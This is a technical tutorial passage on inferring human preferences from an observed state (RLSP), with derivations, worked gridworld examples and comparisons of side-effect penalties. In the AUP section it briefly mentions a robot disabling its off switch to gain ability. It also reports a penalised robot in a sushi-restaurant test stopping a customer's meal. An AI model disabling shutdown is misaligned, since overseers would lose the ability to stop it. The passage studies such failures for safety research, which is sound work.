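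The last factor is the gradient that Maximum Causal Entropy IRL would use if the robot had observed all of $\tau$. The robot didn't observe $\tau$, so it averages these gradients over every past consistent with the state it observed, weighting each by its current estimated probability.

Suppose Alice has acted twice and the robot finds the vase broken. Three pasts fit this observation. The vase is broken for one time step in one of them and for two time steps in the other two. At $\theta = 0$, each past gets a weight of one third. At $\theta = -1$, the past in which the vase broke late gets 58% and the other two get 21% each, because someone who dislikes broken vases is more likely to have broken one late than early. The robot therefore uses its current guess about Alice to infer what she did, and then uses that inference to revise the guess.

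Statisticians use the same formula for many models with unobserved variables. *Efficient preconditioned stochastic gradient descent for estimation in latent variable models* (2023) calls it the Fisher identity and points out that $\theta$ appears in both the gradient being averaged and the probabilities used as weights.

### The gradient for one past

To use the identity, the robot needs $\nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta)$ for a complete trajectory. As with full demonstrations, only the probabilities of Alice's choices depend on $\theta$. The log probability of each choice is $Q_t(s_t,a_t) - V_t(s_t)$, so the robot needs the gradients of $Q$ and $V$.

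Differentiating the soft value equations gives

$$\nabla_\theta V_t(s) = \sum_a \pi_t(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta Q_t(s,a)$$

$$\nabla_\theta Q_t(s,a) = f(s) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \nabla_\theta V_{t+1}(s')$$

The slope of the soft maximum is an average over actions, weighted by Alice's choice probabilities. Substituting one equation into the other shows that $\nabla_\theta V_t(s)$ equals the features of the present state plus the average of the same gradient one step later. Repeating this up to time 0 adds up the features of the states Alice can expect to pass through, which gives her expected feature counts from state $s$ onwards. Shah and colleagues write these as $\mathcal{F}_t(s)$. In the vase room, $\mathcal{F}_t(s)$ is the expected number of time steps with a broken vase under the current policy, starting from $s$.

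The contribution of a single choice to the gradient is then

$$g_t(s_t,a_t) = f(s_t) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s_t,a_t)\, \mathcal{F}_{t+1}(s') - \mathcal{F}_t(s_t)$$

and the gradient for the whole trajectory is the sum of these contributions:

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta) = \sum_{t=-T}^{-1} g_t(s_t,a_t)$$

The contribution $g_t$ compares what Alice could expect after choosing $a_t$ with what she could expect before choosing. If the action leads to more time with a broken vase than her policy produces on average from that state, the slope for broken vases is positive. If all her actions lead to the same amount, the slope is zero. This is the case at every step after the vase has broken, because she can no longer affect it.

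### Outcomes that Alice did not choose

Most accounts of Maximum Causal Entropy IRL give a simpler gradient, the feature counts in the demonstrations minus the counts that the fitted policy expects. Shah and colleagues trace it to Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), and show what separates it from the exact gradient by rearranging the sum above:

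$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta) = \sum_{t=-T}^{0} f(s_t) \;-\; \mathcal{F}_{-T}(s_{-T}) \;+\; \sum_{t=-T}^{-1} \Big( \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s_t,a_t)\, \mathcal{F}_{t+1}(s') - \mathcal{F}_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) \Big)$$

The first two terms are the familiar comparison between observed and expected counts, with the expectation taken from this trajectory's starting state. The last term corrects for luck. At each step, it averages the values for the states that could have followed Alice's action and subtracts the value for the state that did. In a deterministic world only one state can follow, so the correction is zero and the simple formula is exact even for a single trajectory.

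To see the effect of chance, suppose we change the vase room so that Alice makes one move before the robot looks. She can go around the vase, which is safe, or squeeze past it, which knocks it over half the time. At $\theta = 0$ she picks either with probability 0.5, so the expected number of time steps with a broken vase is 0.25. Now suppose the robot watches her squeeze past, and the vase survives.

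The simple formula gives $0 - 0.25 = -0.25$, which would lead the robot to conclude that Alice dislikes broken vases, even though she has just risked breaking one. The exact gradient is $0 + 0.5 - 0.25 = +0.25$, because squeezing past had a 50% chance of breaking the vase. If the vase had fallen over, the simple formula would have given $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$, while the exact gradient would still have been 0.25. Alice made the same choice in both cases, so the robot should draw the same conclusion about her.

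The two wrong answers, $-0.25$ and $0.75$, average to the right one. With thousands of recorded crossings, the vase would survive about half of the squeezes and the errors would cancel. Gleave and Toyer make the same point when they derive the simple formula. One step in their proof requires the demonstrations to follow the true transition probabilities. A finite set of recordings may not follow them exactly, but the approximation is reasonable when the set is large. A household robot observes only one state, so it has no other crossings to average over.

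The error persists when the robot hasn't watched Alice and only finds the vase whole. Either she went around the vase (probability 2/3), or she squeezed past without breaking it (probability 1/3). The exact gradients for these pasts are $-0.25$ and $+0.25$ respectively, and their weighted average is about $-0.083$. The simple formula gives $-0.25$ for both, so it makes the evidence look three times as strong as it is.

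Lindner and colleagues leave the correction out of their later version for larger worlds, arguing that it takes a lot of computation and is zero in expectation. The expectation is zero over everything that might have followed Alice's actions, but the robot averages only over pasts that agree with the observed state, and these over-represent the lucky or unlucky outcomes that led there. Leaving the correction out therefore biases the estimate unless the world is close to deterministic. In the squeezing example, the correction averages about $+0.17$ over the two pasts.

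Evidence from ordinary IRL suggests that such errors matter in practice. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies the older model that ignores the causal order of events. It found that a standard way of computing gradients is only approximate when the environment involves chance, and that the approximation made the learned rewards worse.

### The algorithm

The identity still sums over 1.1 trillion pasts, but the Markov property lets the robot avoid listing them. For each state and time, the robot can keep one running total for all the pasts that pass through that state at that time, and carry these totals forward one step at a time. This is dynamic programming. In *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah likens the algorithm to value iteration, the standard way of solving a small MDP.

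Let $p_t(s)$ be the probability that Alice is in state $s$ at time $t$ under the current weights. RLSP performs each update as follows.

1. **Solve for Alice's policy, working backwards.** Start from $V_1(s) = 0$ and apply the soft value equations at times $0, -1, \dots, -T$. This gives $\pi_t(a \mid s)$ for every state and time.

2. **Compute the expected feature counts, also backwards.** The base case is $\mathcal{F}_0(s) = f(s)$, and for earlier times

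$$\mathcal{F}_t(s) = f(s) + \sum_{a,\,s'} \pi_t(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a)\, \mathcal{F}_{t+1}(s')$$

3. **Compute the state probabilities, working forwards.** The base case $p_{-T}(s)$ is the distribution over starting states, which the robot has in advance. Then

$$p_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,\,a} p_t(s)\, \pi_t(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a)$$

4. **Accumulate the gradients in the same forward pass.** The base case is $G_{-T}(s) = 0$, and

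$$G_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,\,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \pi_t(a \mid s)\, \big( p_t(s)\, g_t(s,a) + G_t(s) \big)$$

5. **Divide.** The gradient of the log-likelihood is

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \frac{G_0(s_0)}{p_0(s_0)}$$

6. **Add the gradient of the log prior and update the weights.** For a Gaussian prior centred at zero with standard deviation $\sigma_\theta$ and a step size $\alpha$,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \left( \frac{G_0(s_0)}{p_0(s_0)} - \frac{\theta}{\sigma_\theta^2} \right)$$

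The robot then returns to the first step with the new weights, which imply a new policy, and repeats until the weights stop moving.

The recursion for $G$ is the derivative of the recursion for $p$. Each $G_t(s)$ is the gradient of the probability that Alice is in state $s$ at time $t$. A slight change in one of her weights can affect this probability in two ways. It can change how likely she is to reach the states from which $s$ is accessible (the $G_t$ term), and how likely she is to take an action leading to $s$ once she is in those states (the $p_t\, g_t$ term). Dividing by $p_0(s_0)$ turns the gradient of a probability into the gradient of its logarithm.

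The division requires $p_0(s_0)$ to be above zero. If the robot assumes Alice started in a state from which she couldn't have reached the observed state in $T$ steps, no past is consistent with the observation and the gradient is undefined.

Each pass visits every combination of time step, state, action and next state once, which takes about $T \times |S|^2 \times |A|$ multiplications, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. The passes for $\mathcal{F}$ and $G$ multiply this by the number of features, because they carry one number per feature. In most small worlds, an action can lead to only one or two next states, so the robot can skip the rest. With 1,000 states, four actions, 20 steps and deterministic transitions, a pass covers 80,000 combinations. Doubling the horizon doubles the work but squares the number of action sequences.

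The number of states is a more serious limit. A room with 25 floor squares and ten objects that can each be whole or broken has $25 \times 2^{10} = 25{,}600$ states. With 20 such objects there are about 26 million, and the robot has to go through all of them several times for each update. In larger worlds, it needs to sample likely pasts instead of covering every state, as Deep RLSP does.

### One update in the vase room

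In the vase room with $T = 2$, the robot finds the vase whole. It starts with $\theta = 0$, so it models Alice as equally likely to step on the vase or walk past it.

| Time | $\mathcal{F}$, whole | $\mathcal{F}$, broken | $p$, whole | $p$, broken | $G$, whole | $G$, broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-2$ | 1.25 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $-1$ | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.375 | 0.375 |
| $0$ | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.3125 | 0.3125 |

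The robot fills in the two $\mathcal{F}$ columns from the bottom row up. At time 0, a broken vase has a count of 1 and a whole vase has a count of 0. At time $-1$, a whole vase has an even chance of breaking, so its expected count is 0.5, while a vase that is already broken has a count of 2. At time $-2$, the expected count for a whole vase is half of 0.5 plus half of 2, which is 1.25.

It then fills in the other columns from the top row down. Alice's first choice contributes $g = 0 + 0.5 - 1.25 = -0.75$ if she walks past and $+0.75$ if she steps on the vase. She does each with probability 0.5, which gives the $\mp 0.375$ in the second row. Walking past on her second choice contributes $-0.5$, so for a vase that is still whole at the end,

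$$G_0(\text{whole}) = 0.5 \times \big( 0.5 \times (-0.5) - 0.375 \big) = -0.3125$$

The two $G$ entries in each row always add up to zero. The probabilities in a row add up to one whatever $\theta$ is, so any probability that one state gains must come from the other. This sum is a useful check on a program.

The gradient is $-0.3125 / 0.25 = -1.25$. Since the room is deterministic, the shorter calculation gives the same answer. The only past that fits the observation has zero time steps with a broken vase, and the expected number under the policy is 1.25, so the gradient is $0 - 1.25 = -1.25$. If the robot had found the vase broken, the gradient would have been $0.3125 / 0.75 \approx 0.42$, a third as large and with the opposite sign.

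The prior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its gradient is zero at $\theta = 0$. A step size of 0.5 therefore moves the weight to $-0.625$. Under this weight Alice is more careful, and the expected number of time steps with a broken vase is only 0.80. The prior now adds 0.625 to the gradient, which makes the overall gradient $-0.17$. The next three updates move the weight to $-0.711$, $-0.724$ and $-0.727$, where it settles.

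This is the MAP estimate given earlier. At this value of $\theta$, the expected number of time steps with a broken vase under the policy is 0.73, compared with zero in the only past consistent with the observed state. The gradient of the log prior exactly offsets this difference. For $T = 1$, Alice has had only one chance to break the vase, so the gradient at $\theta = 0$ is only $-0.5$ and the estimate is only about $-0.40$.

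Without a prior, the gradient would stay negative for every finite weight, and the size of the estimate would depend on when the programmer stopped the search.

### More than one explanation

Gradient ascent finds a peak, but not always the highest one. In a deterministic world, full demonstrations don't cause this problem, because the log-likelihood curves downwards everywhere, so it has no false peaks. A single observed state can cause the problem if very different pasts fit that state.

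Suppose Alice walks down a hall in two stretches. In each stretch she can use a carpeted lane or a bare one, and $\phi$ is her reward for each step on carpet. An umbrella stand is in the way of anyone who changes lanes halfway, and it falls over if she does. The robot finds the stand upright and Alice at the far end, so she either stayed on the carpet throughout or avoided it throughout. The likelihood is

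$$p(s_0 \mid \phi) = \frac{1 + e^{2\phi}}{(1 + e^{\phi})^2}$$

This is 0.5 at $\phi = 0$ and 0.91 at both $\phi = 3$ and $\phi = -3$. A person with a strong preference either way would stay in one lane, while an indifferent person would change lanes half the time. The robot has learned that Alice probably feels strongly about the carpet, but not whether she likes it.

If the search starts at $\phi = 0$, it doesn't move. One of the two pasts contains two steps on carpet and the other contains none, so the average is one, which is also the expected number under the policy. The gradient is therefore zero, even though $\phi = 0$ is a local minimum of the likelihood rather than a maximum.

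To tell the difference, the robot needs the second derivative. *Bayesian copula-based modelling for multi-type spatio-temporal epidemic data* (2026) gives the general formula, the Louis identity. It averages the curvatures of the individual pasts and adds the variance of their gradients. In the hall, each past has a curvature of $-0.5$. The gradients of the two pasts are $+1$ and $-1$, so their variance is 1, and the total is $+0.5$. The log-likelihood curves upwards here because the gradients of the pasts that fit would move the weight in opposite directions.

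A prior with a standard deviation of 1 subtracts 1 from the curvature, which replaces the valley with a single peak at $\phi = 0$. The robot would then report that Alice has no preference, although the evidence favours a strong one. With a standard deviation of 3, there are two peaks, at about $+1.92$ and $-1.92$, and the robot's answer depends on which side of zero it starts its search. Searching from several starting points would find both peaks, but a single weight still could not describe what the robot has learned.

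### Sampling the whole posterior

Shah and colleagues also tried an alternative that keeps the whole posterior distribution. It uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that here sample possible weights from each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The approach resembles that of *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), which infers a distribution over rewards from an expert's recorded actions.

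The sampler starts from weights drawn from the prior. It always accepts a proposed change that raises the product of the likelihood and the prior. If a change lowers that product, the sampler accepts it with a probability equal to the new product divided by the old one.

In the vase room with $T = 2$ and a unit Gaussian prior, a sampler at $-0.5$ accepts a proposal of $-1$ about 98% of the time and a proposal of $+0.5$ about 29% of the time. After many proposals, the samples have a mean of about $-0.77$ and a standard deviation of about 0.81.

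Shah and colleagues preferred RLSP because the sampler was slow and noisy. The sampler must compute a new policy for every proposal, even those it rejects. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies this as the main computational burden of Bayesian IRL in general, since a sampler may have to solve the planning problem thousands of times. The proposals also go in random directions, whereas RLSP follows the gradient, and this disadvantage grows with the number of weights. In their experiments, Shah and colleagues sampled a full distribution but used only its mean.

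That comparison dates from 2019, and samplers have improved since. The 2024 method works mainly with the values of actions and derives the rewards from them, which avoids planning, so each step takes much less computation. This also makes gradients easy to calculate, so the sampler can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the slope of the posterior instead of proposing at random. In tests on demonstrations, it scaled better than an earlier sampler. A robot with only one observed state would still need a forward pass over all states for each proposal to sum over the possible pasts.

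A full posterior would be most useful where RLSP's estimate is zero. In the room where Alice crosses by carpet or bare floor and leaves no footprints, the estimate for carpet is zero because the observed state contains no information about that weight. In the hall with the umbrella stand, the estimate under a narrow prior is zero because two opposite explanations cancel. A weight can also be close to zero because Alice had many chances to act on a preference and behaved as an indifferent person would. RLSP returns roughly the same number in all three cases, but the robot should treat the feature as safe to ignore only in the last one.

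The robot can ask Alice when it is uncertain about a weight. Shah and colleagues suggest that it could also ask when it is confident about the weight but the reward she has specified gives it the opposite incentive.

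## Combining the inferred reward with the robot's instructions

A robot that maximised only the reward found by RLSP would often stand still. RLSP assumes that Alice was pursuing this reward when she produced the observed state, so that state usually has at least as high a reward as any other. If the robot has the option of staying idle, that is then one of its best options. Shah calls this a "status quo bias" in his dissertation. The half-finished apple picking is an exception, because further change there would increase the inferred reward.

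People usually instruct a robot to change something about the current state. Shah and Krasheninnikov give the example of a messy room. The reward inferred from the mess won't favour cleanliness, but Alice may want the robot precisely to tidy up. The inferred reward $\theta_{\text{Alice}}$ and the specified reward $\theta_{\text{spec}}$ therefore conflict, and the robot has to act on some combination of them.

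### Adding the two rewards

In their experiments, Shah and colleagues simply add the weights:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\, \theta_{\text{spec}}$$

The number $\lambda$ (lambda) sets how much the instruction counts.

Suppose the only features are whether the vase is broken and whether the robot is at the purple door. The two-step vase room gave a weight of $-0.73$ on a broken vase under the narrower prior and provided no evidence about the door. The instruction puts a weight of 1 on being at the door and 0 on a broken vase. The final reward is then $-0.73$ for each time step with a broken vase and $\lambda$ for each time step at the door.

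Suppose the vase stands in a narrow passage and the robot can't reach the door without breaking it. The robot has ten time steps. If it goes to the door, the vase is broken for eight steps and the robot is at the door for six, for a total reward of $6\lambda - 5.84$. If it stays put, its reward is 0. The robot therefore breaks the vase if $\lambda$ is above about 0.97 and otherwise stays put. Neither the observed state nor the instruction determines whether $\lambda$ should be above or below that threshold.

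Choosing $\lambda$ is easier if the robot can go around the vase. Suppose this detour takes four steps longer than the direct path. It earns $2\lambda$, which beats staying put for any positive $\lambda$ and beats breaking the vase for any $\lambda$ below 1.46. If the robot has 100 time steps instead of ten, the upper limit rises to about 18, because the detour still loses only four steps at the door, while the vase would lie broken for 98. Adding the rewards works well when some course of action satisfies both, because many values of $\lambda$ will then lead the robot to take it.

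The right range also depends on the prior used to infer Alice's reward. With a standard deviation of 3, the weight on a broken vase was $-1.87$, which raises the threshold in the blocked passage from 0.97 to 2.49. Shah and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ for RLSP and for the methods they compared it with. They could score the robot against a true reward they had written themselves, but the designer of a real household robot has no such reward.

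### Using the instruction as a prior

Shah and colleagues also tried putting the instruction into the inference itself. The Gaussian prior is now centred on the specified reward instead of on zero, and the resulting MAP estimate is the final reward:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \arg\max_\theta \left[ \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) - \frac{\lVert \theta - \theta_{\text{spec}} \rVert^2}{2\sigma_\theta^2} \right]$$

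A small $\sigma_\theta$ keeps the result close to the instruction, and a large one lets the observed state move it further away.

In the door example, the Bayesian rule gives the same weights as addition with $\lambda = 1$, because the instruction and the observed state concern different features. The rules differ when both concern the same feature. Suppose Alice decides to make a mosaic and tells the robot to break the vase, with a specified reward of $+1$ for each time step that the vase is broken. Addition gives $1 - 0.73 = +0.27$, so the robot breaks it. The Bayesian rule with a standard deviation of 1 gives about $-0.15$, so the robot leaves it intact. This rule treats the intact vase as evidence against her new instruction, because someone who had wanted the vase broken all along would have been unlikely to leave it whole.

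The rule uses Bayes' theorem, but Shah and colleagues identify a weakness in its prior, which assumes that Alice's reward while she was arranging the room was probably close to the reward she now gives the robot. She is probably giving the instruction because she wants to change what she arranged, so the two rewards should differ predictably. An accurate prior would reflect that difference, but if it put little probability near the specified reward, the robot would have no incentive to do what she asked.

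The Bayesian rule has an advantage when the instruction and the inferred reward agree. If the instruction already gives a broken vase a weight of $-1$, adding the inferred reward changes the weight to $-1.73$. The Bayesian rule changes it only to $-1.37$, because a person with a weight of $-1$ would often have left the vase whole anyway.

To compare the rules, Shah and colleagues fixed $\lambda$ at 1 and varied the standard deviation of the prior in three of their small test worlds. Ordinary planning often produced identical behaviour, so they also planned with some randomness to make differences visible. The two rules performed very similarly, but addition was slightly more robust to the choice of standard deviation. Addition also works when the inferred and specified rewards use different features, because the robot can add the two reward values without matching up their weights.

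### Separating Alice's task from her background preferences

The inferred reward includes whatever Alice was doing at the time. If she was on her way to a black door, RLSP may give that door a positive weight, and the sum will draw the robot towards the black door when she has asked the robot to go to the purple one. Likewise, a robot that has inferred a liking for harvested apples may pick apples instead of doing its assigned task, and Shah and colleagues are unsure whether anyone would want this.

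They suggest splitting $\theta_{\text{Alice}}$ into $\theta_{\text{task}}$, which covers her errand, and $\theta_{\text{frame}}$, which covers background conditions such as keeping vases whole. The robot would then maximise $\theta_{\text{frame}} + \lambda\theta_{\text{spec}}$ and leave her errand to her. The name "frame" comes from the frame problem in AI, the difficulty of stating everything that should stay the same when something changes.

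A single observed state can't show which part of the inferred reward comes from the person's task and which part is background, because the state's likelihood depends only on the sum of the two. Shah and Krasheninnikov propose using data from many people who have different tasks but share the background conditions, or from one person whose tasks change. The part that stays constant across tasks is then the background.

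*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies such data when the robot knows each task's reward. It proves that one task is never enough to identify the background reward, but that the robot can find it quickly if it chooses the tasks. Suppose Alice can stay where she is or walk to a spot with a reward of zero, and her background reward for staying is between $-1$ and 1. If she stays when the task adds nothing, her background reward for staying is at least 0. If she then leaves when the task subtracts 0.5 from the reward for staying, it is at most 0.5. Each task halves the range, so ten tasks narrow it to about 0.002. This requires Alice to act optimally, because one mistake would make the robot keep the wrong half of the range.

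Tasks in ordinary life aren't so convenient. For tasks that arrive in any order, Amin and colleagues have the robot propose a policy each time, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal is clearly worse than what they would have done. The maximum number of clearly worse proposals grows roughly with the square of the number of reward weights. If the tasks are all alike, the robot may never identify the background reward, but it rarely needs to identify it to do those tasks well.

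In *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) tested the split on a simulated robot arm. In one experiment, the background preference was that the arm should move at a certain speed whatever its task. They supplied the task reward and 60,000 demonstrations of a single task by an artificial expert. The learned background reward had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true one, and a new agent trained on it did not keep to the speed. When the demonstrations came from several tasks, the correlation was 0.88 on a task the method had not seen. A new agent trained on this reward moved at an average speed of 0.69, compared with 0.81 for the expert and 0.32 for an agent trained on the task reward alone.

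These were full demonstrations, thousands for each task. One observed state from each of many homes would be much weaker evidence, though the same reasoning would apply. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that two sources of data leave less ambiguity together than either does alone, provided that each resolves something the other doesn't. It adds that most sources seem to leave similar ambiguities within one fixed environment, so data from several environments could help more.

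The background could also take the form of constraints, as in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023). A constraint works well when, for example, the robot must never break a vase. Glazer and colleagues object that a hard constraint can't express milder preferences, such as using less electricity when it makes little difference.

### Asking about a conflict

Shah and Krasheninnikov regard adding the two rewards as a simple way to demonstrate RLSP. Ideally, they write, the robot would notice when the rewards conflict and ask Alice how to proceed. In the blocked passage, asking her about the vase would help more than tuning.

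Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, built a version of this for robots that learn from demonstrations. If someone carries a cup past a laptop at widely varying distances, the robot can't tell whether the distance is unimportant or the person was concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The robot looks for relevant features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person had been attending to them. It then names the feature it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations that take that feature into account. In simulation and in a study with people teaching a real robot arm, the robot recovered the reward better with these targeted requests than with random requests or passive collection.

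A household robot that sees only a single state can't compare demonstrations to decide what to ask, so it would have to choose its questions using the posterior over Alice's weights.

### Acting while the conflict is unresolved

The robot may have to act before Alice answers. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes a case where Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have said "toast" to impress her friends, or she may want to eat better but keep giving in. Learning from her words and learning from her choices will produce conflicting estimates of her reward, each with high confidence, so at least one will be wrong.

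If both models of Alice were correct, the robot could multiply their likelihoods. When one is wrong, every candidate reward is very improbable according to one source or the other. Normalising the product then turns small differences between bad explanations into apparent confidence. Krasheninnikov and colleagues instead want the robot to become less certain, and to keep its options open until it learns more. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), starts from the two estimated rewards and produces a distribution over rewards:

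1. Draw a random fraction $b$ between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories, with a fraction $b$ generated by an agent pursuing the first reward and the rest by an agent pursuing the second.
3. Fit one reward to the whole set with Maximum Causal Entropy IRL.
4. Repeat with new values of $b$.

Maximum Causal Entropy IRL matches feature counts, so each fitted reward leads to expected counts that are a mixture of those produced by the two original rewards. It follows that an agent pursuing any reward in the distribution does at least as well, by the true reward, as it would under the worse of the two originals. (The proof assumes the same Boltzmann-rational planning throughout.)

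Adding the two rewards can lead to behaviour that neither would cause alone. Suppose one reward counts only feature A and the other only feature B. The robot can choose a state with 1 unit of A, a state with 1 unit of B, or a state with 0.8 of each. It would choose one of the first two states under either reward alone, but the third under their sum. If the vase is broken only in the third state, adding the rewards causes the robot to break a vase it would otherwise have left intact. Krasheninnikov and colleagues use a counterexample of this form. MIRD avoids the problem because the vase stays whole in every trajectory it simulates.

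They tested the methods in a small simulated kitchen, where flour can become either pasta or dough, and dough can become either cake or toast. The robot's planner penalised actions that would reduce what it could still achieve under the rewards in the distribution. In one test, the first reward strongly favoured cake, the second strongly favoured toast, and both slightly favoured pasta. When the two rewards were added, the robot made cake or toast. With MIRD it made dough, which kept both possible but ruled out pasta. A variant called MIRD-IF allows for errors in individual weights by mixing weights from the two rewards. Its distribution therefore included the possibility that Alice might want only pasta, and the robot saved the flour. Which result is better depends on how much one trusts the original rewards. If both lead to the same bad behaviour, MIRD will repeat it.

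In another test, the kitchen already contained a cake. RLSP inferred from this a weight of about 0.1 on cakes, and the specified reward gave cakes a weight of 1. With most methods the robot made another cake, as it should when both rewards favor cake. The exception treated each reward as a noisy Gaussian measurement of the true one. It gave cake an average weight of 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.71, which leaves a 22% chance that Alice dislikes cake, and the robot did not make another.

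When one reward was much larger than the other, it was least likely to dominate under MIRD and MIRD-IF. However, these methods sometimes made the robot do nothing when it should have made dough, because the IRL step had given dough a negative weight. All of these experiments used a toy world with known dynamics, and fitting a new reward for every sample could require too much computation in a realistic one.

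### Learning from several sources jointly

Recent work has returned to multiplying likelihoods, using neural networks to make the calculation practical. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) infers one reward from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and interventions that stop the robot. Each kind of feedback has its own likelihood, so nobody has to choose a $\lambda$ to weight them against each other, although each likelihood still needs assumptions about how reliable the person is. On one grid, averaging separately learned rewards scored 47 and joint inference scored 95, where 100 is roughly what an agent achieves with the true reward.

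Baur and colleagues also tested the problem that worried Krasheninnikov and colleagues, by making the model wrong about one source at a time. On two grids, joint inference kept at least 90% of its performance when the model was wrong about comparisons, ratings or stops, but performance fell to 38% and 50% when it was wrong about demonstrations. More sources can therefore compensate for some errors, but not reliably for a wrong model of how the person acts. This is a concern when inferring rewards from an observed state, because the state's likelihood depends on such a model. The feedback was also simulated, and real people's errors may be harder to compensate for.

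*Masked IRL* (2025) uses the instruction to identify what matters and the demonstrations to infer how it affects the reward. The method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than earlier methods that used language. It may work poorly in Alice's case because the vase matters but her instruction doesn't mention it.

### Why the inferred reward is not a complete utility function

However the robot combines its evidence, it should not maximise the inferred reward without limit, as if it were a complete account of what Alice wants. Alice makes mistakes, and RLSP's model of her allows only for random ones. The robot can avoid those random mistakes. For example, at a weight of $-0.73$, the model predicts that Alice would break the vase within two steps about 49% of the time, while a robot maximising the same reward would never break it.

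But suppose Alice keeps her glasses on a shelf she doesn't know is loose. RLSP attributes their position to her preferences, so the robot will leave them there, or put them back if someone moves them. Without a model of her mistakes, the robot can't separate what she wanted from what she got wrong, so it can't do better than she did. Shah proposes treating the inferred reward as a prior belief about a reward that only Alice knows, and updating it as she and the robot interact. If she moves the glasses after learning about the shelf, the robot can revise its estimate instead of putting them back.

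## Tests in gridworlds, compared with penalties on change

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five gridworlds, which are small simulated rooms divided into squares. Each world has a known starting state, an observed state, a true reward that covers everything Alice cares about there, and a specified reward that leaves something out in all but one case. RLSP infers Alice's weights from the two states, and the robot plans with the sum of those weights and the specified reward. The robot's score is its expected true reward as a fraction of what the best possible policy would earn.

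The robot never receives the true reward, so it can score well only if something else compensates for the missing information. With RLSP, the robot tries to infer what Alice wants. The tests mainly compare RLSP with penalties on change, which make the robot cautious but give it no information about Alice.

### Three rival methods

The simplest rival plans with the specified reward alone, which shows how much the omission costs. A second one, the deviation penalty, subtracts the distance between the present features and those of the observed state:

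$$R(s) = \theta_{\text{spec}}^\top f(s) - \mu\, \lVert f(s) - f(s_0) \rVert$$

The penalty weight $\mu$ (mu) sets how strongly the robot resists change. (The paper prints a plus sign before the last term, but the term acts as a penalty.) The penalty applies to any change in the features, regardless of who caused it or whether Alice would mind.

The third rival is relative reachability, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues introduced in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). It penalises the robot for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. Let $\rho(x, s)$ be the highest probability with which the robot could ever get the world from state $x$ to state $s$, and let $b_t$ be the state the world would be in at time $t$ if the robot had stayed idle from the beginning. The robot then loses $\mu$ times the following amount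 at each step:

$$d(s_t, b_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s} \max\big(\rho(b_t, s) - \rho(s_t, s),\; 0\big)$$

In a deterministic world $\rho$ is always 0 or 1, so the penalty is the share of all states that the robot could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach. Making new states reachable does not reduce the penalty, because the maximum sets every gain to zero.

Suppose a room has 25 squares, two of which hold vases that break if the robot steps on them. Counting the robot's position and the condition of each vase, there are 96 possible states. Breaking one vase puts 47 of them out of reach, for a relative reachability penalty of 0.49 at every later step. Breaking both puts 71 out of reach, for a penalty of 0.74. An older criterion depended only on whether the robot could still get back to the baseline state, so the first broken vase already incurred the full penalty. Krakovna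 and colleagues point out that this gives the robot no reason to spare any more vases. They also define a discounted version of relative reachability, in which a state counts for less the longer it takes to reach, but Shah and colleagues tested the undiscounted version.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed a related penalty in *Conservative Agency* (2019). Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), replaces reachable states with achievable goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, and the robot pays for any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

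$$\text{penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \big|$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the expected total discounted reward the robot could collect if it took action $a$ and then pursued auxiliary reward $i$ as well as possible, and $\varnothing$ is doing nothing. The auxiliary rewards need not resemble anything Alice wants. Turner and colleagues drew them at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects. They attribute this to overlap between goals, since a smashed vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, probably including the one the designer forgot. AUP also penalises gains in ability, because a robot that disables its off switch can achieve more afterwards than one that allows a shutdown. Shah and colleagues discuss this kind of penalty but did not test it.

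### Why doing nothing is usually safe

Relative reachability and AUP both compare the robot's actions with inaction, a choice that needs some justification. Shah and colleagues argue that inaction is an appealing baseline because people have already arranged the state to suit themselves. Most changes to a room arranged this way make it worse, so a robot that does nothing usually does well. Inaction would have no special merit if an earthquake had just scattered everything in the room.

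Turner and colleagues state a similar assumption for each of three baselines. Penalizing departures from the starting state assumes that the world was already in good order when the robot was switched on. Comparing outcomes with what would have happened if the robot had never acted assumes that processes already under way will put things in order. The third baseline, stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing at that step only, and assumes that people and other processes keep rearranging the world in response to what the robot does.

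Each assumption can fail. Krakovna and colleagues built a small gridworld sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. When they penalised departures from the starting state using relative reachability or AUP's measure, the robot took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating the sushi would be an irreversible change. It scored 0, where 1 is the best possible score, and a robot with no penalty scored 0.8.

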